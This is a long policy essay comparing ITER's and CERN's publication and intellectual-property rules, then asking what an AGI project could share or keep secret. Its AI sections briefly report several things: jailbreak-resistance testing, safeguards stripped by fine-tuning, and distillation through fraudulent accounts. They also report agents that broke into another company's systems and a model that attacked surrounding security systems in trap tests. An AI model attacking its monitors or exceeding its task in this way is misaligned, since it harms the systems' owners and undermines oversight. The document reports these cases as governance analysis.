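Article 10.1 of the ITER Agreement, as printed in the Official Journal of the European Union, requires the ITER Organization and its members to "support the widest appropriate dissemination" of the information and intellectual property they generate. This duty is fairly weak, because "support" requires effort but no particular outcome, and "appropriate" leaves room to hold something back. A member could probably defend withholding one report, but trying to keep everything secret would break the rule.

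Article 10.2 is stricter but narrower. It applies only to the ITER Organization and only to scientific results, which ITER must ensure are "published or otherwise made widely available after a reasonable period of time". The delay is meant to let ITER obtain "appropriate protection". The Agreement doesn't specify how long a reasonable period is.

Patent law explains why the negotiators allowed a delay. Suppose ITER's engineers discover that a new coating stops the chamber wall from eroding. If they publish the recipe before applying for a patent, they will normally lose the chance to patent it in Europe, and competitors can use it without a licence. If they apply first, they can publish the next day. The patent office will normally publish the application 18 months after they file it, so patent law gives them little reason to keep the result secret for longer.

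A government could try to extend the delay by arguing that "protection" includes keeping a trade secret, since the Agreement's annex treats trade secrets as intellectual property. But a trade secret needs protection for as long as it is valuable, which may be forever. If this argument applied to scientific results, the reasonable period might never end, which would cancel the duty to publish them.

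ITER's Council adopts the detailed rules on disseminating information by consensus or, failing that, by weighted vote, so no single government can veto them.

Article 3 of the annex also gives each member the right to translate, copy and publicly distribute information that comes directly from the project, for non-commercial uses. Korea could translate an ITER technical report and put it online for students, as long as it named the authors, but the article does not oblige it to. This right does not cover trade secrets, so Korea could not post a supplier's confidential welding manual. ITER must protect that manual under a confidentiality arrangement, and the annex sets no end date for the secrecy.

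ITER has not yet operated its reactor, so nobody knows how quickly it will publish the most valuable results. The rule has so far applied only to the design, construction and research that come before operation.

Wright, Haramia and Swiney (2022), in *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program*, cite ITER as a model of open sharing. They are responding to two scholars who fear that if the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) succeeded, governments would fight to monopolise communication with aliens. They argue that rivals such as the United States and China have already chosen to cooperate on fusion, even though fusion could also upset the balance of power. They quote Article 10.2 in support but stop just before the words that allow a delay.

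The missing words barely weaken Wright and colleagues' argument, because a short delay to obtain a patent would not give one government a monopoly. They also point out that all the members have equal rights to the intellectual property the ITER Organization generates. But equal rights for the seven members don't give the public access. Someone looking for a model of public access needs to know about both the delay and the limits on who may use the inventions.

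### Neither treaty has an exception for danger

CERN's rule requires it to publish its results unconditionally, while ITER's allows a reasonable delay to protect intellectual property. Neither rule makes an exception for scientific results that would be dangerous to publish.

The closest the ITER Agreement comes to letting the project keep scientific results secret is Article 20.5, under which members need not transfer technology if their export controls forbid it. But that article covers technology transfers by members, whereas Article 10.2 requires the ITER Organization to publish science. The Council can also propose, by unanimous vote, that governments add the project's technology to international export control lists. This might restrict who could buy a component, but it would not in itself allow ITER to keep its scientific results secret. ITER must also obey French law on protecting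 the site from malicious acts, which could justify keeping the guards' plans secret, but probably not a measurement of the hot gas in the reactor.

CERN would have even less legal freedom to withhold a dangerous discovery. The Convention sets no deadline for publication, so CERN could take time to check the result, but it could not delay publication indefinitely by continuing to check. The Council could stop the research before it produced more results of the same kind. CERN could keep the first result secret permanently only if all the member states agreed to amend the Convention.

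CERN's founders did not need an exception to the publication rule because they had chosen a subject outside the secret parts of nuclear physics and did not expect anyone to learn how to build a weapon from a paper on high-energy particles. An exception would also have made it harder to reassure governments that the laboratory had no secrets.

ITER's founders were working closer to weapons, but governments had declassified magnetic fusion almost half a century earlier. Before signing the Agreement, the parties had a complete engineering design for the machine from an earlier project of Euratom, Japan, Russia and the United States under the auspices of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The main danger was that someone would misuse the tritium or the equipment, and publishing papers would not give anyone access to either. The founders could therefore restrict the use of materials and technology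 while letting everyone read the science.

Delaying publication works well when the purpose is to secure a patent or give scientists the first use of their data. Once they have filed the application or finished their analysis, publishing no longer threatens either. A dangerous result is still dangerous after a delay, so waiting helps only if someone uses the time to prepare a defence, and for some results there may not be one. If an AGI project discovered how to make a virus more contagious, CERN's rule would require it to publish the method, and ITER's would give it time to apply for a patent first.

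## How ITER's members share inventions

The ITER Agreement's Annex on Information and Intellectual Property determines who can get permission to use the inventions used in ITER. An engineer may need that permission to copy a part of ITER even after reading in a journal how it works. Inventors keep the rights to their inventions, but their governments must make sure that the other members can obtain licences. How much inventors must share depends mainly on whether they made the invention for ITER or already had it, and on what the user wants to do with it.

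The annex, published with the treaty in the Official Journal of the European Union, distinguishes background from generated intellectual property. Background intellectual property is what a participant had before the Agreement took effect in October 2007 or has developed outside it since. Generated intellectual property is what participants produce while carrying out the Agreement. Most parts of the reactor contain both kinds.

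### Inventions made for ITER

Suppose a Korean company building sections of ITER's reaction chamber invents a welding process that keeps thick steel from warping. It patents the process and licenses it to other manufacturers for 3 percent of the price of each chamber they weld with it.

Korean law determines whether the company or the Korean state owns the process, and the owner may patent it in any country. Korea must promptly tell the other members and the ITER Organization about inventions it owns and any patents it seeks. If Korea decides not to seek a patent in Brazil, for example, it must report that too, and the ITER Organization may then apply there.

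Korea must also license the process, on terms that depend on the field of use, meaning the activity the licence covers. The terms are most generous for publicly sponsored fusion research, for which Korea must give every other member and the ITER Organization a free, irrevocable licence. Each member can sub-license it to users in its own territory. A public institute in Japan that wants to weld a €10 million test chamber needs only a sub-licence from the Japanese side and pays nothing, whereas an ordinary customer would owe the Korean company €300,000. The institute may not use the sub-licence to make chambers for sale.

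An American company that wants to sell fusion power stations has to pay for a licence. Korea must offer the United States a licence for commercial fusion on terms at least as good as any other customer gets, and the US government can pass it on to American companies. At a rate of 3 percent, the company would pay €1.2 million to weld a chamber worth €40 million. If a Chinese customer had already negotiated 2 percent, the American company could insist on the same rate and pay €800,000. It might find out about the lower rate, because members must keep records of their licences and make those records available to each other. Korea can't refuse a customer who accepts these terms, and it can revoke the licence only if the customer breaks the contract. But the annex sets no maximum price, so the Korean company could charge everyone 15 percent.

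The boundary between research and commerce is unclear for companies doing government-funded research. The free licence covers publicly sponsored fusion "programmes", and for new inventions the annex doesn't restrict sub-licences to public institutes. An American start-up could argue that it may use the weld free of charge in a project funded by the US Department of Energy, and that it owes a royalty only when it builds for customers. The negotiators had little reason to settle this point. According to the ITER Organization's *ITER enters a shared-information era*, hardly any private fusion companies existed when they wrote the Agreement.

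A shipbuilder that wants to use the weld on hulls has no right to it, because outside fusion the annex only encourages members to make commercial arrangements. The Korean company may refuse, charge 10 percent, or give one shipyard an exclusive licence. If the shipbuilder makes warships, Article 20's limit to peaceful uses is a further obstacle.

These duties bind Korea, and Korea must write matching terms into its contract with the company. If the company refused to license the weld for fusion, Japan would complain to Korea, and Korea would have to enforce the contract. Since the rules apply equally to every member, Korea can't license the weld to Japan and the United States but withhold it from China and Russia, unless its export controls forbid the transfer.

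### Technology that suppliers already had

The duties are weaker for background property. A company that has spent decades improving its welds would hesitate to work for ITER if doing so gave its competitors everything it knew. Arnoux (2011) reports in *Safeguarding ITER inventions* that David Campbell, who chaired ITER's board on intellectual property, called background property the more delicate subject. He wanted a protection system that would create trust between ITER, the members' agencies and industry.

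Suppose the Korean company had patented its weld years before it won the ITER contract. Korea would owe the others a free research licence only if the company used the weld in something it supplied and the weld was necessary to build, run or repair the machine or to do research with it. The ITER Council can extend this duty to other background property, but only before the members invite bids.

If the weld meets these conditions, the Japanese institute again pays nothing. But members may pass on a free licence for background property only to research institutes and universities, so the American start-up with a government grant would not be entitled to one.

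For commercial fusion, Korea must use its "best efforts", meaning it must genuinely try but doesn't have to succeed. It can try to make the finished component available on reasonable terms instead of licensing the process. The American company might then be able to buy a welded chamber without learning how to make one.

Trade secrets get even more protection. Suppose the company never patented the weld and keeps the instructions in a confidential manual. If ITER needs the manual, Korea must ensure that the ITER Organization can use it free of charge to build, run and repair the machine. ITER's engineers may otherwise use it only for research connected with the facilities and for the safety and quality checks that regulators require. If the ITER Organization misuses the secret, it must pay for the damage.

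The other members don't receive the manual. Korea must use its best efforts to offer Japan's public programme either a paid licence or the finished part, on terms no worse than other customers get. The institute could use the patented weld for free, but at the usual 3 percent it would pay €300,000 to use the secret one.

This protection applies only to secrets that a supplier brings to the project. If the company develops a secret process while working for ITER and writes it down, the process is generated property, and the other members are entitled to a free licence to use it for public research. They would presumably have to keep the process confidential, but Korea could not use its secrecy as a reason to refuse the licence.

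Suppliers therefore have a reason to present new secrets as old ones. ITER guards against this by requiring a company to declare its background property before it wins a contract, according to *Intellectual Property in the ITER Legal Framework* (Grammatico, 2013). The company can change the declaration later only with a justification that ITER accepts, and it can't announce halfway through the work that its reports contain trade secrets. But it could still do its most valuable research outside the ITER contract, where its discoveries count as background property.

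### Inventions by ITER's own staff

The ITER Organization owns whatever its staff invent for the project, including staff lent by a member government. It must license these inventions to all the members, and any royalties go into its budget. At the end of 2024 it had 1,092 staff, including 97 from China, 93 from Russia and 41 from the United States (ITER Organization, 2025).

The annex gives members broader rights to ITER's own inventions than to those of suppliers. The free licence covers all fusion research and development, whether or not a government sponsors it. The paid licence covers "commercial use", without the word "fusion". Read literally, this would let an American company test an ITER engineer's weld in its own laboratory free, and would entitle a Japanese shipbuilder to a licence to use the weld in cargo ships at the same rate as other customers. The negotiators may not have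 intended such broad rights. The ITER Organization's *Intellectual property* says the rules depend on whether the use is public fusion research, commercial fusion or something else, and does not mention broader rights to ITER's own inventions.

### Outsiders and members that leave

A British start-up has no member government that could give it a sub-licence. The Korean company may license its new weld to the start-up directly, but only under rules for non-members that the Council must set unanimously, so any member can block a more generous rule. The same rules govern licences that the ITER Organization gives to outsiders. The annex has no equivalent restriction on a supplier's background property, so the Korean company could license an older patent to the start-up on whatever terms they agreed.

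The start-up might get around the problem by opening a subsidiary in France. Members may sub-license for commercial fusion to "domestic third parties" in their territory. A French subsidiary could plausibly qualify, but the sub-licence would not cover work in Britain.

| User | Weld invented for ITER | Older weld, patented | Older weld, kept secret | Weld invented by ITER's staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
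| Japanese public institute, for fusion research | Free | Free if ITER needs it | Best efforts to offer a paid licence or the finished part, if ITER needs it | Free |
| American company, for commercial fusion | Paid licence on the best terms any customer gets | Best efforts to offer the part or a licence | Best efforts to offer the part or a licence | Paid licence on the best terms any customer gets |
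| British start-up | Only under the Council's rules for non-members | Whatever the supplier agrees to | Whatever the supplier agrees to | Only under the Council's rules for non-members |
| Shipbuilder in a member country | Whatever the supplier agrees to | Whatever the supplier agrees to | Whatever the supplier agrees to | Arguably a paid licence on the best terms any customer gets |

Existing licences continue after a member withdraws and after the Agreement ends. If Japan left ITER, its institutes could keep using the Korean weld for public fusion research, and the other members' institutes could keep using Japanese inventions. Japan would probably have no right to use anything the others invented after it left, since the annex only requires them to license inventions to members. The Council would have to settle any questions about intellectual property that the treaty left open.

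The annex does not apply to inventions that France makes while dismantling the reactor, so France does not have to license them. Euratom must still give the other members all relevant information from that work, including unpublished information.

### What the members have declared

ITER keeps a database in which the members record their inventions. One entry comes from Hyun-Kook Shin, who worked on ITER's electrical converters at the Korean Domestic Agency, which supplies Korea's share of the machine. Attaching a semiconductor device to a metal conductor by hand took three people. Shin invented and patented a clamp that lets one person do it faster. According to the ITER Organization's *ITER Members share inventions and solutions*, the other members can obtain rights to such inventions, nearly always through free and irrevocable licences. The clamp is useful to anyone assembling the same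 equipment, but governments are unlikely to dispute the rights to it.

The same article, which is undated, puts the number of records in the database at 33, and the number has probably grown since. Not all of the records are inventions. *The framework for sharing ITER intellectual property* (Takano, 2016) explains that the database also includes suppliers' declarations of background property, publications and licences.

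The total still seems low. Figures in the ITER Organization's annual report add up to almost 4,000 contracts awarded by the members by the end of 2024. Even if the database had grown tenfold and every record were an invention, there would be fewer than one invention for every ten contracts. Much of the work may use methods that companies already had, and some inventions may go unreported. The head of the Korean agency said that companies needed training and incentives to declare what they had invented, and Campbell wanted to train ITER's staff to recognise intellectual property.

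The Council adopted detailed rules on intellectual property in November 2009. A working group had drafted them that spring. *Intellectual property management and the dissemination of information* (Maas, 2009) lists the topics the group discussed: how to protect background property, when to publish, how to train staff, and what happens to the rights once the ITER Organization dissolves. Following these rules, ITER set up Campbell's board in February 2011. The board planned to meet every six weeks, and one of its first tasks was to design rewards for inventors. ITER's articles only outline the rules and do not give the conditions for licensing to companies in non-member countries.

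### Private fusion companies ask for access

The annex gives rights to governments, which can pass them on to companies. This suited a field in which public laboratories did almost all the research. By early 2025, at least 45 companies were developing commercial fusion, 25 of them in the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025). Many wanted to avoid repeating tests that ITER had already done.

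In November 2023 the ITER Council asked ITER to work with private fusion companies, and more than thirty of them came to a workshop at its headquarters the following May. David Kingham of Tokamak Energy, a British company, said it had been hard to get information from ITER. Personal contacts with ITER's scientists had helped somewhat, but he wanted official procedures that were easy to use.

ITER's explanation was partly legal. Members may pass generated property on to companies for fusion development, but many of ITER's documents also contain background property belonging to someone else, so staff must check them before release. ITER also had an estimated one million or more documents and had not catalogued them well, so a company with a good claim to an invention might not know which document described it.

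ITER opened a help desk for private companies on 1 November 2024. A company, which must be based in a member country, asks for documents, ITER checks them for export restrictions and other people's intellectual property, and the company signs a user agreement (Coblentz, *Launch of the Private Sector Fusion Engagement project*, 2024). In April 2025, ITER was processing 600 documents for 14 companies (ITER Business Forum, *IBF 25 Private Sector Perspectives*, 2025). By April 2026, it had shared more than 10,000 (ITER Organization, *Private Sector Fusion Engagement Project*). That is still only about one percent of the estimated total, and the figure doesn't show how many requests ITER refused or whether companies got the documents they most wanted.

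Private companies have also gained access to the expert groups where members' scientists coordinate tokamak research. Previously, their staff could attend only occasional meetings by invitation. Loarte (2025) explains in *ITPA and IMAS now accessible to privately funded fusion initiatives* that the groups rest on separate international agreements, so ITER could not open them alone. The groups' coordinating committee agreed to admit companies in January 2025, and the countries behind one of those agreements then had to amend it. Two companies, Commonwealth Fusion Systems from the United States and ENN from China, have since completed the formalities, so potential competitors from rival countries can now attend the same technical meetings.

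Some of ITER's knowledge is available to everyone, including the British. In late 2025, ITER released its main software for modelling the hot gas in the reactor as open source. It could publish the code it owned outright, but first needed permission from the owners of background property to publish the rest. ITER is also publishing a handbook on the machine's design and the lessons from building it, and plans to release all the chapters by the end of 2026.

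Companies can also learn from ITER by hiring its suppliers. The ITER Organization's *Private sector workshop* quotes Jack Cohen of Commonwealth Fusion Systems, who said at a workshop in 2025 that much of his company's money went to firms that had worked on ITER, and that their experience made his job far easier. A buyer who only wants a well-made part needs no sub-licence from a government. Such purchases may be one of the quickest ways for knowledge to spread from ITER, and the annex hardly affects them.

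### Britain after Euratom

Britain was never itself a party to the Agreement, so it did not legally withdraw from ITER when it left Euratom in 2020. The article that preserves a withdrawing party's licences therefore does not clearly apply to Britain. Euratom still has its licences, but it can pass them on only within its own territory, which no longer includes Britain. A British institute that already had a sub-licence would have to rely on the wording of that sub-licence.

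Britain could have regained its place in the project through a deal with the EU, but in September 2023 its government decided against one, partly because British companies, unable to bid since 2020, had already missed too many contracts. It promised up to £650 million for a national fusion programme instead. ITER's Director-General, Pietro Barabaschi, replied that he still trusted Britain would want to stay involved in some form, according to the ITER Organization's *Post-Euratom UK "open" to collaboration with EU and ITER* (2023).

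Britain could seek a cooperation agreement with ITER like those of Australia, Canada and Kazakhstan, but every member, including Russia, would have to approve it. *UK mulls associate membership of ITER fusion project after ditching full participation* (Science|Business, 2023) quotes Greg De Temmerman, a former coordinating scientist at ITER, as saying that members get access to all the project's intellectual property by default, while associated countries negotiate access project by project.

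Britain would avoid that vote by returning through Euratom. World Nuclear News' *As JET's vital role celebrated ... could UK rejoin Euratom in 2028?* reports that a European Commission official has urged Britain to take part again from 2028. A few British engineers still work at ITER with the Council's approval, but the ITER Organization owns whatever they invent for the project.

### Sharing with China

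The annex entitles China to the same licences as the United States, but American critics of ITER have mostly raised other objections. The Congressional Research Service lists Congress's concerns as the project's cost and delays, and whether taking part gives American companies an advantage. In 2017, as in previous years, Senate appropriators called for the United States to leave ITER during a long dispute over funding, according to AIP's *National Academies Panel Warns Against US Withdrawal From ITER*.

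The main American worry about China is that it will build faster. In September 2025, a company head told a House committee that the next decade of fusion breakthroughs would happen in China (Christa Marshall, *DOE needs reorganization to develop fusion, industry leaders say*, 2025). Ylli Bajraktari, who runs the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, warned at an event in April 2026 that China could dominate fusion as it does solar panels, through subsidies and mass production. At the same event, a US Department of Energy official said her department wanted to rely less on Chinese parts, Asia Times reports. Neither is reported to have asked ITER to stop sharing inventions with China.

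The complaint most relevant to the annex came from Tone Langengen of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank. She said in April 2025 that China had been "sending people out, taking back a lot of information". She was describing China's fusion effort in general and did not accuse it of breaking ITER's rules.

Laban Coblentz, then ITER's head of communications, spoke about the same fears. An American, he said he wanted his country to win the race, but he thought every country would end up building fusion plants. Asia Times reports that he said others should stop worrying that China steals intellectual property and "steal back" by copying what China does well. His main example was how fast China builds conventional nuclear power stations.

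Joe Manchin, a US senator, had accused Chinese scientists of stealing from American laboratories. According to Coblentz, Manchin toured ITER in 2022 and then told its American staff that he could see a "light at the end of the tunnel". Coblentz represents ITER, and the story shows at most that one critic of China supported the project.

Coblentz's reply doesn't address the worry that China may make better use of the shared knowledge than its partners do. The annex partly addresses it, because China must share too. For example, China makes all of ITER's magnet supports, and if its suppliers invent something while making them, American laboratories can use the invention free of charge for public fusion research. The United States has gained from this kind of exchange, according to US ITER's *ITER Value* (2025), which lists know-how and intellectual property among the benefits to American industry.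 But equal licences don't guarantee equal benefits, because a country with more factories, engineers and money for new reactors can put the same invention to more use.

China seems to have used its opportunity well. Richard Pitts, a physicist at ITER, told the Deccan Herald that China had learned a great deal from the project and was now applying that knowledge to its own machines. Some of it probably came from experience rather than licences, since a Chinese engineer who works at ITER for five years goes home with skills that the annex doesn't cover. To prevent this, the United States would have to keep Chinese engineers out of the project, because renegotiating the annex would not stop it.

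## What an AGI project would need to keep secret, and whether it could stay civilian

ITER's criteria for sharing inventions would not be enough for an AGI project. The project would also have to ask how much a rival would gain from each piece of knowledge, how soon the rival would discover it independently, and what the public would gain from publication. The answers for model weights are very different from those for a mathematical proof, so a single rule would be too open for some knowledge and too secretive for the rest.

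### Model weights

The weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are the most valuable thing an AGI project could lose. A rival with a copy could run the model without paying to train it, and could also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further to change its behaviour. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) warned that fine-tuning can strip out a developer's safeguards and add dangerous abilities. A developer also can't recall weights it has released or make users install a corrected version.

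The public would gain something from open weights, because outsiders could inspect the model without asking permission, researchers could build on it, and no single company or government could decide who uses it. Seger and colleagues accepted that openness had served most software well, but expected that some future models would be too dangerous to release, at least until society had better defences.

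Their main alternative was structured access, in which the developer keeps the weights on its own computers and users send requests to the model. The developer can then refuse a request, cut off a user, or give auditors deeper access than the public gets.

Seger and colleagues thought that models at the time were arguably not yet capable enough to pose the most extreme risks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model, GPT-6 Astra, that the company believes has crossed its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore planned to release the model but limit its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first, then open them to more people who defend computer systems.

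Structured access reduces misuse but doesn't eliminate it. OpenAI tested Astra with prompts designed to trick it into helping with prohibited cyber work, and it refused 91.5 percent of them, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Because some prompts still got through, OpenAI also monitors what users do. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without that monitoring and train it to stop refusing.

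A company may not be able to stop a determined state from stealing its model weights without government help, according to a RAND report cited in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025). A government project would have that help. But if several governments each held a copy of the weights, a thief could target the worst-guarded one, and the other governments might never learn which copy had leaked.

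A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In a method called distillation, the rival sends the model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had done this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic competes with these developers, and outsiders can't easily check its figures. If they are roughly right, structured access protects a model's weights better than its abilities. A project could limit distillation by admitting fewer users, but then the public would get less from the model.

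### Training methods, data and computing plans

A training method is a procedure for teaching a model, such as grading its attempts at a problem so that it learns from them. A rival that learns the method can skip the failed experiments that led to it, though it still needs chips and data. Methods are harder to guard than weights in one respect, because an engineer can remember a method and explain it to a new employer.

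Publishing methods has helped even the countries that now worry about it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives the example of Microsoft Research Asia, a lab that the American company set up in China in 1998. In 2015, a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that made it practical to train networks with many more layers. American developers could use the design as freely as Chinese ones.

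Companies have since become more guarded. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing current and former researchers, reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The embargo is much shorter than the delay on CERN's collision data, but in AI six months may be long enough for a competitor to catch up.

The value of training data depends on where they came from. Any well-funded rival can collect text from the web, but it would take money and time to reproduce thousands of worked solutions that a project commissioned from chemists. The public has an interest in what went into the model, since authors may want to know whether the project used their books, and patients may want to know whether it used their records. A project could answer those questions by describing the data or letting an auditor search them, without giving anyone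 the chemists' solutions.

Computing plans show how large a model the project intends to train and when. They would help a rival decide whether to speed up, and might show a saboteur which site to attack. Hastings-Woodhouse advises the leaders of a government project to prepare for sabotage or military threats as the project nears its goal. Even if the plans were secret, a rival could estimate much of them from chip orders, construction sites and electricity supply. If governments agreed to limit AI development, they would have to disclose part of the plans, because inspectors can't check a limit on computing power without knowing where the chips are.

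### How long a lead lasts

The best public evidence on how quickly others catch up comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), published by Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, compares them with closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on an index that combines many tests. Epoch AI earlier estimated the lag at three months.

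The true gap may be larger. The article *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Adjusting Epoch AI's figure by that factor would make the lag nearly eight months. The article also warns that testers may overstate the gap if they run open models through outside companies whose versions perform worse than the originals.

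The lag also varies with the kind of advance. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. But after OpenAI's o1-preview showed what a model could do by working through a problem at length before answering, the first really capable open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, appeared only four months later. Once others knew that the approach worked, they could concentrate on finding out how.

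These figures compare publicly available models, so they may understate the lead of a project that kept its best model to itself, because rivals would have no outputs to imitate and might not know what was possible. The figures also don't cover a rival that steals the weights, which could catch up in a few days. An AGI project could reasonably plan to keep a training method to itself for between a few months and a year or two. Rivals could rediscover the method before a patent office would publish an application for it.

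### Dangerous abilities and software flaws

A test for dangerous abilities might find that a model can break into a well-defended browser. The test also produces the means of repeating that finding, including the test questions, the prompts that drew out the model's best performance, and the working attack.

OpenAI has published findings of this kind before releasing a model. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out critical cyber abilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. The announcement gave defenders almost four weeks' notice before Astra began to reach customers. Rivals also learned from it that such a model was possible, which may have encouraged some to build one, but they would have learned that from the release anyway.

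The tests and prompts needed to repeat the result are more sensitive. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a good test for a dangerous ability gives anyone trying to build that ability a way to measure progress. Testers also look for prompts that make a model perform at its best, and developers can use the same prompts to improve their products. For example, the instruction to "think step by step" raised scores on many tests, and some developers later built it into their reasoning models.

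Astra's tests show how closely the two can be connected. OpenAI gave the model 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, to see whether it could turn them into attacks. During the test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. A full record of the test would therefore have shown readers how to break into other people's computers. OpenAI published the scores and said it was reporting the two flaws to V8's maintainers.

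An unreported software flaw is useful to a spy or a criminal, but it may not stay secret for long, since another developer's model could find it within months. Publishing it immediately would expose everyone who hasn't yet installed a fix. The usual compromise is to tell the maintainers privately, give them time to repair the software, and then publish. This is one of the few cases where a fixed delay makes dangerous knowledge much safer.

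A government that sponsors an AGI project may prefer to keep a software flaw the project finds secret, so that its own spies can use it. The United States already has a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to report a flaw or keep it secret. In a joint project, that decision would also affect the partners, because a government that learned of the flaw before the software's maintainers did could use it against another member whose ministries ran the same software.

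### Publishing science while withholding the model

OpenAI's mathematical results show that a developer can publish what a model discovers without releasing the model. In September 2026, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the company published a proof about whether the equations for the motion of fluids can break down, a question open for about 90 years. It said the proof came from an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it announced the release of 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results. OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. The average result took as much computing power as three hours of OpenAI's most expensive chatbot service.

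Such a release gives a rival the theorems and some evidence of how good the model is, but not the ability to produce hundreds more. The public also gets the theorems, and can check many of them because OpenAI translated their proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step of an argument. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results have a Lean version. A mathematician can verify those without knowing anything about the model.

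Mathematics is unusually easy to check, though, because a reader needs only the proof. Checking a claim that a new compound slows a cancer takes a laboratory and perhaps a clinical trial. Even the mathematics was hard to follow. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found a paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor.

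Withholding the model also left claims about it unverified. An advisory group of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind each result, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI followed much of the advice but withheld the prompts and the computing time for individual problems. It said nearly every paper came from one agent answering a single prompt. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who said people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. An AGI project that only had to publish its "scientific results" could likewise share its theorems and drugs without giving outsiders a way to verify how it had found them.

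People outside the project also need to know what happens to their unpublished work. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had also been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the wider question of whether researchers can safely use an AI company's tools for discoveries they haven't published. ITER's trade-secret rules cover documents that a supplier hands over for a known purpose. A scientist who discusses an idea with an AGI project's model would need a similar promise of confidentiality, and a way to check whether the project had kept it.

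Some scientific results would be too dangerous to publish at all. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, notes that Anthropic spent $100,000 running its Claude Mythos Preview model to look for weaknesses in cryptography, and found some. A weakness in a widely used cipher is a mathematical discovery, but it could let a spy read other people's messages. Anyone drafting a duty to publish science would have to decide whether it covers such discoveries.

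### Safety research that rivals could share

Safety methods look like the easiest knowledge to share, because an accident with one country's model could harm another country. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues say this worked partly because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

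AI safety methods are often harder to separate from the technology they make safer. One of the best known, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It made models less likely to give harmful answers and also more useful. A country that shared such a method with a rival would therefore help the rival build a better product.

Bucknall and colleagues therefore weigh four risks of cooperating. Cooperation could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal other national secrets, or give a partner a chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They conclude that two kinds of research are best suited to cooperation between rivals.

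One is verification, meaning ways to check what someone claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. Checking a claim the other side has already made reveals little about how to build a better model. Developing the method together also gives both countries more reason to trust it. But an inspector who counts chips in a data centre may also see how its owner guards it, and a country could secretly build in a flaw that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people who find flaws.

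The other is shared protocols, which are written rules and best practices. Rivals could agree on what counts as an AI accident and whom to tell about one, or on a general standard for protecting model weights. Such protocols mostly record what both sides already know. The danger is political, since a government or company may push for standards that favour its own industry.

Shared infrastructure and tests of models are harder. A rival could use a jointly owned computing cluster to train a military model, and a serious test of cyber abilities may reveal weaknesses in a country's own networks. Bucknall and colleagues don't rule out either, but they suggest that rivals start with less sensitive subjects, such as a model's tendency to produce false or biased content. Their paper compares risks without trying to measure benefits, so it can't show that the safest areas to work on together would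 also prevent the most harm.

A developer can also publish a model's safety results without revealing how it achieved them. After some of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test in July 2026, OpenAI built a trap to see whether its models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task. With the usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI attributes the improvement to changes at several stages of training but describes them only in general terms, so customers can see that Astra did better without other developers learning enough to get the same result from their own models.

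| Knowledge | What a rival gains | How soon it could catch up alone | What the public gains from disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The whole model, without the cost of training or the safeguards | Months to build something comparable | Independent study and use, but no way to recall a dangerous model |
| Training methods | Fewer failed experiments | Months to a year or two | Faster research elsewhere |
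| Data and computing plans | Expensive data; knowledge of the project's schedule and sites | Quickly for web data and large building sites; slowly for commissioned data | A check on the use of private or copyrighted material; evidence for arms control |
| Results of danger tests | Proof that something is possible and, from the full record, a way to do it | Once it has a similar model | Time to prepare defences |
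| Safety methods | Safer models and sometimes more capable ones | Unclear | Fewer accidents, whoever builds the model |
| Software flaws | A way into other people's computers | Possibly months | Repaired software, if the maintainers hear first |
| Scientific results | The same knowledge as everyone else | From months to decades | New medicines, proofs and technologies, except where the result is itself dangerous |

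### Bostrom's argument and the case against secrecy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom also rejected a simple choice between open and closed AI development. His *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) considers separately the effects of sharing source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He thought more openness would mostly benefit society in the short term, but worried about its long-term effect on a race to build advanced AI.

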